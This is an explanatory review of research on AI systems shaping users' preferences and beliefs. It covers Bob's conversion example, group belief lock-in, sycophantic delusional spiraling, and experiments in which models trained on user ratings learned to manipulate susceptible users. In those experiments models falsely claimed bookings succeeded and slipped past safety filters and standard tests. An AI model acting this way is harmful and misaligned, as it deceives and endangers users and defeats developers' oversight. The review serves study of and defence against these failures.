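Carroll and colleagues define $R_\theta$ as whatever a good learning method would infer from a person in state $\theta$, so it can reflect passing moods and false beliefs as well as values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, and few people would call that a change of preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree, but they doubt that learning methods can reliably distinguish such cases from real changes of preference.

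### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Seeing the content makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob's scores depend on which state he is in:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

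Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{H-1}, \qquad r_t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is Bob's rating of step $t$, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up reward. Bob starts in his natural state and rates the first piece of conspiracy content at −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every piece from then on at +100. Showing him the content at every step earns $100(H-2)$, and doing nothing earns $10H$. Doing nothing therefore earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing the content earns more over three (100 versus 30), and the gap widens as $H$ increases.

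The AI converts Bob without being instructed to, because conversion is the best way to get high ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have nearly the same objective, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. In later experiments with simulated users, language models learned to manipulate the users who rated them.

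The result depends on the scores Bob gives. A defender of the objective could say that if Bob truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored the first step at −10,000, and the AI would have left him alone over any short horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh those of his former self, and the escalation would have no end. Adding the scores together also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which the scores do not establish.

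The same numbers also fit a case in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on the couch. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates nudges at +100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of this nudge and object to Bob's conversion, although the two problems are mathematically identical. A rule based only on the scores must treat them alike. A designer needs further facts to tell them apart, such as whether the AI misled the person.

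### Serving the preferences a person started with

An obvious fix is to judge every step by the person's initial preferences, replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ in the formula. If Bob is in his natural state when the interaction starts, the AI now does nothing, as most people would want.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI, it keeps showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest for some unrelated reason, the AI's best strategy is to convert him back, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob every month what he wants may not help, because he will keep asking for conspiracy content as long as the AI keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start. If the client approves of an unhealthy way of thinking then,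 the chatbot may keep encouraging it when the client would otherwise have begun to question it.

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can also cause those preferences to change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition gets him to start writing and then keeps him writing, even though he now scores every step at −10.

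### How far ahead the system plans

Designers can also change the horizon, but researchers have disagreed about whether to lengthen or shorten it. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that a longer horizon has several effects at once.

A system that plans only one step ahead cannot learn a form of influence that takes five steps. Other influence is possible with a short horizon but not worthwhile, as with Bob, whose conversion yields a net gain only from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of Bob's case for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the long-run average rating per step is higher after the change than the best the AI could achieve without it, then every optimal policy brings about the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the loss from changing the person is finite, while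 the gain keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds it.

These results favour short horizons, but longer horizons can reduce clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. A system that optimises only for the next click recommends clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the lost trust and recommends real news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

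In one artificial example, changing the person is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and for no others. A real system can influence people in many ways, each with its own range of horizons, so no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence. For example, a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might give the system enough time to learn how to make users addicted.

### Eight objectives

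Carroll and colleagues then compare eight possible objectives. They count an AI as influencing a person if the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have if the AI had always done nothing.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converting Bob pays from the third step |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Converting Bob pays even over one step |
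| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Lock-in, or lasting misery for Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgements the person would have had without the AI | The AI still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Still favours clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
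| Privileged reward | The one judgement that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

The final reward objective is the most permissive, because it ignores the person's earlier objections. If the AI converts Bob in a single step, the converted Bob rates that step +100. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard RLHF for language models, in which people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then score higher by influencing the judge through flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission.

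ParetoUD is their own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward to expect from the AI's policy $\pi$, as judged in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The AI may influence a person only if every version of them that could come about would judge the result at least as good as no AI at all. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no alternative beats for one version without being worse for another.

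This rule would allow a tutor to change a student's tastes if the student would approve both before and after. It also gives a veto to every version of a person that the AI could bring about, however undesirable. In Bob's case, the conspiracy theorist he might become has as much say as Bob does now. The rule permits only inaction for both Bob and Diana, although Diana might have been glad of the nudge.

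Toy examples are enough to prove that an objective can fail, since that takes only one counterexample, but they don't show how often real systems fail in these ways. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows all of a person's possible reward functions and what "doing nothing" would mean, neither of which is easy to establish. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective will be right for every setting, but they point out that people often help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

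### How a group can lock in a false belief

Unlike Bob's case, which has one user, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the beliefs, rather than the preferences, of a whole group that shares one AI. In the paper's argument, the people and the language model count the same evidence more than once.

Suppose $N-1$ users and one language model are estimating an unknown quantity $\mu$, such as how often a medicine causes headaches. In every round, each of them takes a measurement with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. Each keeps a private estimate, which uses only their own measurements, and a combined estimate, which also uses what they have heard from others. They report only the combined estimate.

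A user tells the model that a figure is about 12 percent, based on their own measurements. The model combines this with what other users say and gives an estimate, which the user takes as independent support. The user then repeats their view with more confidence, and the model learns from it again. Both have now counted the user's original measurements more than once, because neither corrects for their influence on the model's estimate.

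A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to the others' reports. With three users, it looks like this:

$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first row of the matrix is for the model, which gives weight $\lambda_1$ to each user's stated confidence. The other rows are for the users, who give weight $\lambda_2$ to the model's stated confidence and do not talk to one another. Each additional user adds a row and column of the same kind. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0 means ignoring it.

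Statisticians measure confidence by precision, which is one divided by the variance. After $t$ rounds, a participant's own measurements have precision $p_t = t/\sigma^2$. Write $q^U_t$ for the precision of a user's combined estimate and $q^M_t$ for the model's. Then

$$q^U_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^M_t, \qquad q^M_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1\, q^U_t$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

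$$q^M_{t+2} = p_{t+2} + (N-1)\lambda_1\, p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\, q^M_t$$

The first two terms come from measurements and grow by a fixed amount per round. The last term is the model's own earlier confidence, returned to it through the users. Every two rounds, the loop multiplies this term by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If that factor is below 1, the term shrinks and new measurements correct old errors. If it is above 1, the term grows exponentially, and measurements that accumulate at a steady rate can never correct those errors.

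The threshold is therefore $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$. Qiu and colleagues derive it from the largest eigenvalue of the trust matrix, $\sqrt{(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}$. At or below the threshold, the group converges on the truth with probability 1. Above it, that probability is 0. (Their theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, but the proof concerns the combined one. A private average of independent measurements converges on the truth regardless.)

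With 100 users and one model, $N$ is 101, so lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1. If both are 0.2, the factor is $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$, and ten rounds of the loop multiply the initial confidence by $4^5$, or about 1,000. Each participant's own evidence grows only tenfold in that time.

### What the theorem leaves open

In this theorem, "false" means not exactly right. The group locks in a value that depends mostly on the earliest measurements, and the errors of 100 people largely cancel if they are independent. With both weights at 0.2, the group's final error would typically be only about a tenth of the error in a single measurement. It would be much larger if everyone began with the same mistake, for example because they had all read the same faulty article. In either case, the group would be far too confident to correct itself.

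The theorem also assumes that neither the users nor the model account for the feedback loop. Users treat the model as an outside authority, and the model treats their opinions as new evidence. A user who realised that the model was partly repeating its users would give it less weight. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to users who trust the model to different degrees and change their minds slowly, provided that the product of the two weights, summed over all users, stays above some constant greater than 1. The result would not apply if users quickly lost trust after a visible mistake.

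Group size matters even more. The threshold looks easy to cross with 100 users because each new user adds to the model's confidence while the weights stay the same. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the model only averages its users' confidence, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the threshold becomes $\lambda_2 = 1$. Lock-in would then require users to give the model's stated confidence more than its face value, regardless of the number of users. Whether lock-in is a realistic danger therefore depends largely on how training combines many people's opinions, which the theorem assumes.

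Evidence in the model is also weak and arrives slowly, so no single measurement is decisive, whereas a programmer who runs code sees at once whether it works. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion as forces against lock-in, but leave open how these would interact with the feedback loop. Their argument seems most relevant to questions that are hard to check, including moral and political ones, although it is less clear what the true value $\mu$ would be for those.

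They also ran a simulation with such questions. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people, whose opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that they consulted and that drew its views from theirs. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. However, the instructions described the authority as an expert, required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and forbade them to call the issue complex, which may have pushed them towards the extremes. The simulated people also received no new evidence. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement among language models under these instructions, but it is weak evidence about people. Qiu and colleagues also looked for a loss of diversity in recorded ChatGPT conversations.

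### Keeping track of where reports came from

If double counting causes the problem, an AI could learn to recognise evidence it has already counted. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to do this. Suppose a sensor reports that a valve is open, a colleague quotes the sensor, and a summary quotes the colleague. All three reports come from one observation, so they should count as one.

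The team generated artificial cases of this kind in which the text stated which reports were based on which others and gave each source's past record, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. Ordinary training taught the models the right probability for individual cases. The new method added penalties based on comparisons between related cases. It penalized a model if its answer changed when only copies had arrived, if its answer changed by the wrong amount when a new observation followed a string of copies, or if its answer depended on the order of the reports.

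After eight rounds of repetition, the answers of models with ordinary training had drifted by 1.01 and 1.11 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no"). That is enough to move a model from 50 percent to about 74 percent without new evidence. With the new method, the answers drifted by 0.09 and 0.12, enough to move a model only to about 52 or 53 percent. The new method also reduced errors in the response to new evidence by 41 and 44 percent.

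A model could also avoid drift by ignoring everything it reads. Huang and colleagues checked for this with pairs of reports that had the same author and result, and differed only in that one was a copy and the other a new measurement. With ordinary training, the models hardly distinguished between the two. With the new method, the difference in the models' responses was more than three quarters of the correct size.

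The models were also tested in a simple feedback loop with a programmed human, who trusted a model more and repeated its report back more often when the model was more confident. Over three rounds, the new method reduced the drift and the resulting errors by 65 to 77 percent in one model and 79 to 91 percent in the other.

In the lock-in theorem, this corresponds to lowering $\lambda_1$ for opinions that originated with the model. The threshold depends on the product of the two weights, so changing only the AI could prevent lock-in even if users trusted it as much as before. But Huang and colleagues supplied the links between reports and assumed they were correct. Ordinary conversations have no such labels. A user who says that a medicine causes headaches rarely adds that a chatbot told them so last week, and may not remember. The study also had no human participants. The new method trained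 on 13 versions of each case while ordinary training used 7, so some of the gain may come from the extra material.

### Sycophancy and delusional spiralling

Tracking sources would not protect a user from an AI that chooses evidence to please them, because each piece of evidence could be new and even true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a simple case. Someone notices a late bus on a rainy day, guesses that rain makes buses late, and asks an AI for more examples. The AI supplies ones that fit the guess. A rational person who believed that these were a fair sample would grow steadily more confident but get no closer to the truth, because the examples depend only on the guess, which came from one bus. This happens even if the person has no bias towards evidence that confirms their views.

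In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a user whose opinion changes during a conversation. Delusional spiraling is their term for long chatbot conversations that leave people dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. They cite a support group, the Human Line Project, that has documented almost 300 cases.

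In their model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts at 50 percent. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing the other way.
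3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whatever claim best supports the user's stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Each claim then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in one direction or the other. Let $b$ be the user's confidence in the false belief. The chance that the next claim supports it is

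$$\pi b + 0.4(1-\pi)$$

Chandra and colleagues cite tests that put $\pi$ between 50 and 70 percent for leading models of the time. When $\pi$ is 60 percent, the formula exceeds one half once $b$ is above about 57 percent. A single misleading claim raises $b$ from 50 to 60 percent, which is past that threshold, so the next claim is more likely to deepen the user's error than to correct it. The chatbot does not aim to convince the user of any particular claim, and many users spiral towards the truth through the same process.

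Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted those in which the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even when $\pi$ was 10 percent, and it reached half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. A chatbot that made random false claims also misled users, but less often, because its errors did not depend on the user's opinion.

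The first remedy they tested was a chatbot that could not make anything up. It could still mislead by choosing which of the two true facts to mention, since the chance that at least one of them supported the false opinion was $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64 percent. This remedy reduced spiralling, but the rate of spiralling still rose as the chatbot became more sycophantic.

The second was to warn the user. The informed user knew how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how often this one was sycophantic, so they estimated that frequency, $\pi$, along with the safety of vaccines. Spiralling became much rarer, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 10 and 50 percent. Above that, the flattery was frequent enough for users to detect it and stop listening to the chatbot. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases were reported in the press, also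 came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

When the remedies were combined, the truthful chatbot unexpectedly misled informed users more often than the chatbot that could invent evidence did, though informed users still did better with it than uninformed ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces than fabrication, which makes the sycophancy harder to detect.

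However, the informed user has a correct picture of the chatbot, which limits how often they can be misled. A Bayesian with such a picture who starts at 50 percent can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a low rate can affect many people, quoting a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that 0.1 percent of a billion users is still a million people. In this model, a warning that people fully understood and acted on would prevent most of the harm, but real warnings are unlikely to work so well.

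Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This limit applies only to people who learn about the subject from the chatbot alone, as the model's user does for 100 rounds. A person who also asks a doctor about vaccines gets evidence that the chatbot didn't select, and may do better than the ideal reasoner despite being worse at probability. The model may therefore best fit users who have withdrawn from other people, as Torres did when he cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

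## Simulated users and models that learn to manipulate feedback

Bob's case shows that converting a user can be the best way to earn high ratings, but a language model might never find such a strategy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether one would by training small language models on ratings from simulated users, which were also language models. The trained models learned feedback gaming, a form of reward hacking in which a model influences or misleads whoever gives the feedback.

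Companies have good reason to want such ratings, which users give for free. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) adds that the ratings come in large numbers and from real contexts, and may be more representative than trained annotators' judgements.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Ordinary RLHF relies on comparisons, but the user of a live product usually sees one answer and may click a thumb. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from these unpaired ratings, and in the experiments of *KTO* (2024) it did as well as or better than methods that need comparisons. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it first computes how much likelier the answer has become relative to a fixed reference model:

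$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then gives each answer a value, which training tries to raise:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights, and $z$ is a baseline that estimates how far the model has moved from the reference overall. Training makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. *MR-Align* (2025) notes that treating the two kinds of rating separately works well when one is much more common than the other.

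Training raises the probability of an approved answer less strongly as $\sigma$ approaches 1. Williams and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If $z$ is zero and an approved answer has become 20 times as likely, $\sigma$ is only about 0.57, so training continues to raise the answer's probability.

They ran KTO in a loop:

1. The current model holds conversations from 160 starting prompts per environment.
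2. The simulated user rates the model's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest go unused.
4. The model trains once on these examples, and the new version starts the next round.

The data is therefore on-policy in every round. The third step is a workaround, because the simulated users were bad at following an instruction to click only occasionally.

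### What the models learned

The experiments covered four settings with 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 starting prompts for them.

| Setting | The simulated user | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Has a problem such as gambling and wants encouragement to continue | 12 | 76,800 | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its costs |
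| Booking-assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | 4 | 12,800 | Claim success, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | 8 | 25,600 | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | 4 | 12,800 | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

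The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Before the experiment, it almost never gave harmful advice outside the action-advice setting, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour also carried over between settings. For example, a model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings.

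This result is surprising because KTO is a simple method that only reinforces the better-rated replies among those the model happens to produce. The highest-rated replies were often the ones that safety training had discouraged, and small differences in tone between acceptable replies were apparently enough to steer the model in that direction.

### Why a few susceptible users are enough

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That may be a fair assumption for the booking setting, where no user can see the tool fail, but most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes in an assistant's saved memory. Some profiles described a person who relied on the chatbot and was easily convinced, while the others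 described someone independent. Only the users in the first group rewarded harmful encouragement.

Suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and caution 8. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a model that always urges caution averages 7.92, and one that always encourages averages 3.12. A model that encourages the susceptible users and urges caution to everyone else averages 8.02. Whatever the sizes of the two groups, a model that can tell them apart gets a higher average rating than one that treats everyone the same, because it can give each group the reply that group prefers.

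With only 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. The susceptible users fared about as badly as when they made up a much larger share. In a forum post about the work, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the team suggests that the absolute number of susceptible users matters more than their share, just as a model can talk about Paris even if very little of its training data is about Paris. If 0.1 percent of users were susceptible, a product with 100 million users would have 100,000 of them.

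The profiles made the groups easy to distinguish, so the team tried other cues, with half the users susceptible:

- When the only difference was a favourite colour, red or blue, the model learned to target users faster than when the profile called them gullible. The word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.
- When the only evidence was subtle differences in the user's message, the model struggled in conversations of one turn but had no trouble with two.
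- When both groups sent identical opening messages, the model had to work out during the conversation whom it was talking to, and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with others.

The errors in the last case are understandable because, with the ratings supposed above, encouragement earns a higher expected rating whenever the model estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the user is susceptible. Some users who never rewarded harmful advice will therefore get it anyway. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on how common susceptible users are.

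### Safety data, filters and standard tests

One possible remedy is to continue safety training alongside training on user ratings. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from two public safety datasets. Even when these made up 75 percent of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, and only in some settings.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. This often reduced harm, but none of the several versions they tried worked reliably. In some settings, a model learned harmful behaviour even though most of the conversations that passed the filter were harmless. In others, filtering removed the obvious misconduct but left subtler kinds that the judge had difficulty recognising, which can make the remaining problem harder to find.

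Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Two tests checked for sycophancy, meaning whether a model changes its quiz answers or its opinion of a text when the user expresses a view. A third measured how often the model completes sentences with toxic language. Scores barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the therapy-talk model still encouraged harm, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

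The tests contained nothing to suggest a susceptible user, so they did not trigger the behaviour. In the comments under the forum post, one of the researchers guesses that adding the susceptible profiles to the test questions would produce much worse scores. A developer can also inspect replies to the training prompts, which an outside tester usually doesn't have. More recent evaluations measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. An average over many participants can still hide harm to a few.

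Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never involved written reasoning. These examples were selected, and the prompt pressed the model hard for its motives. Such reasoning also may not reflect how the model produces its reply. Still, the examples suggest that a developer who looked for openly stated bad intentions would seldom find any.

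### What simulated users can and cannot show

All the users in these experiments were simulated, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying the ratings in three settings and GPT-4o-mini in action-advice. The booking tool always failed, and users in action-advice who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. Running the loop on real people would have been expensive, and hard to defend ethically because the topics included addiction and violence.

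Their main reply is that the argument needs only a small minority of real users to give feedback like this. That is a good reply to the objection that most people are not gullible, but it doesn't show how common the problem would be in a live product, and they don't claim it does.

Feedback quality seems to be a more serious difference. The simulated users rated every conversation, and each score averaged all the ratings the user model might have given, which removed most of the random noise. The developer then trained on the clearest cases. Real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are sparse and noisy, and the users who give them may not resemble those who don't. Noise could hide a signal from 2 percent of users. But the signal could also be stronger than in the simulation if people who feel validated click thumbs-up more often than others.

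The conversations were also very short, with one or two turns of feedback. The team tried up to ten, but training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The simulated users' preferences did not change either. A therapy-talk user arrived hoping for encouragement, and the model learned to recognise this and provide it. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" partly because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses users already have, but they do not test slow conversion like Bob's.

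### Repeating the experiment on other models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were susceptible. A separate judge model scored the models' harmful behaviour, and the outcome measure was the gap in scores between susceptible users and the rest.

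Larger models exploited susceptible users less in therapy-talk (a correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap) but more in action-advice and political-questions (+0.81 and +0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal to details of the settings, such as whether the instructions cast the model as a therapist and whether it had to infer from the user's writing style that they wanted approval. Larger models may be both more cautious when they recognise a danger and better at guessing what a user wants to hear.

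The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model write several answers to one prompt (five here) and reinforces those that score above the others. If a model almost never writes a harmful answer to a given prompt, GRPO has little chance to reinforce one. Williams and colleagues' method selects the 10 best-rated conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply can enter the training data if one user rates it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers preserves some of its earlier safety, and that off-policy training bypasses this protection.

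Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would go wrong. A sycophancy test did in the action-advice setting, where models that were less sycophantic before training later showed a smaller gap (a correlation of −0.87). All these correlations are rough because they come from only 11 models, five of them from the same family. The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than those in use in 2026. Since larger models did better in one setting and worse in two, the results give little basis for predicting how a current model would behave.

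### Experiments with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on people. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

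Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the story questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
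|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. Each story question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than random guessing. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' own tests but failed the full set. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the errors.

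Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code behind this result and found that the training was far from standard. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward answers only for being plausible, not for being correct. The model in training received stories cut so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original set-up themselves, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

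Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with complete stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but still showed no reward hacking. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result, which looks fragile. They did not rerun the human study or test the other two set-ups. The programming experiment had milder faults, including task descriptions cut short in roughly a third of cases, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if those faults explained most of its effect.

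The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting long inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that a reward model that doesn't see the story imitates a person who has no time to check it. The second point reasonably describes some human oversight, but their paper presented the training as ordinary practice and mentioned neither choice.

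The measurements on people still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its training cannot reward accuracy. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it, training improved accuracy instead. Williams and colleagues had cited the study as a conservative guide to what real users would face, because a model has no information about individual paid annotators and so cannot target their weaknesses. The critique, which shares an author with their paper, weakens the study's support for their argument.

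### Asking for feedback after the consequences

In the booking and shopping cases, the user gives a good rating because they don't yet know how things will turn out, so a natural remedy is to wait until they do. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that a single judgement during the interaction can mislead when consequences come later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

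Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and a chatbot falsely says that a cheap model has it. The shopper buys it and rates the conversation highly. In simplified form, that rating reflects

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}[\,U(s)\,]$$

where $s$ is the true state of the world (here, what the television can do), $U(s)$ is how well the shopper's decision turns out in that state, and $b^H$ is what the shopper believes after the conversation. The chatbot can raise this number by changing $b^H$. Hindsight replaces the belief with an outcome from a simulator:

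$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[\,U(s)\,]$$

The simulator's distribution $P^W$ does not depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still influence which television the shopper buys, but a false claim no longer makes the purchase look better. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot cannot affect its errors.

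The experiment used a simulated shop where the chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer didn't. For the customer, buying nothing was worth 0, buying a product that lacked the required feature was worth −1, and buying a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on its price relative to the cheapest suitable one. Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the simulator. Training with hindsight feedback raised both ratings and the real value to customers, whereas training with ordinary feedback at the end of the conversation raised ratings while the real value fell below zero.

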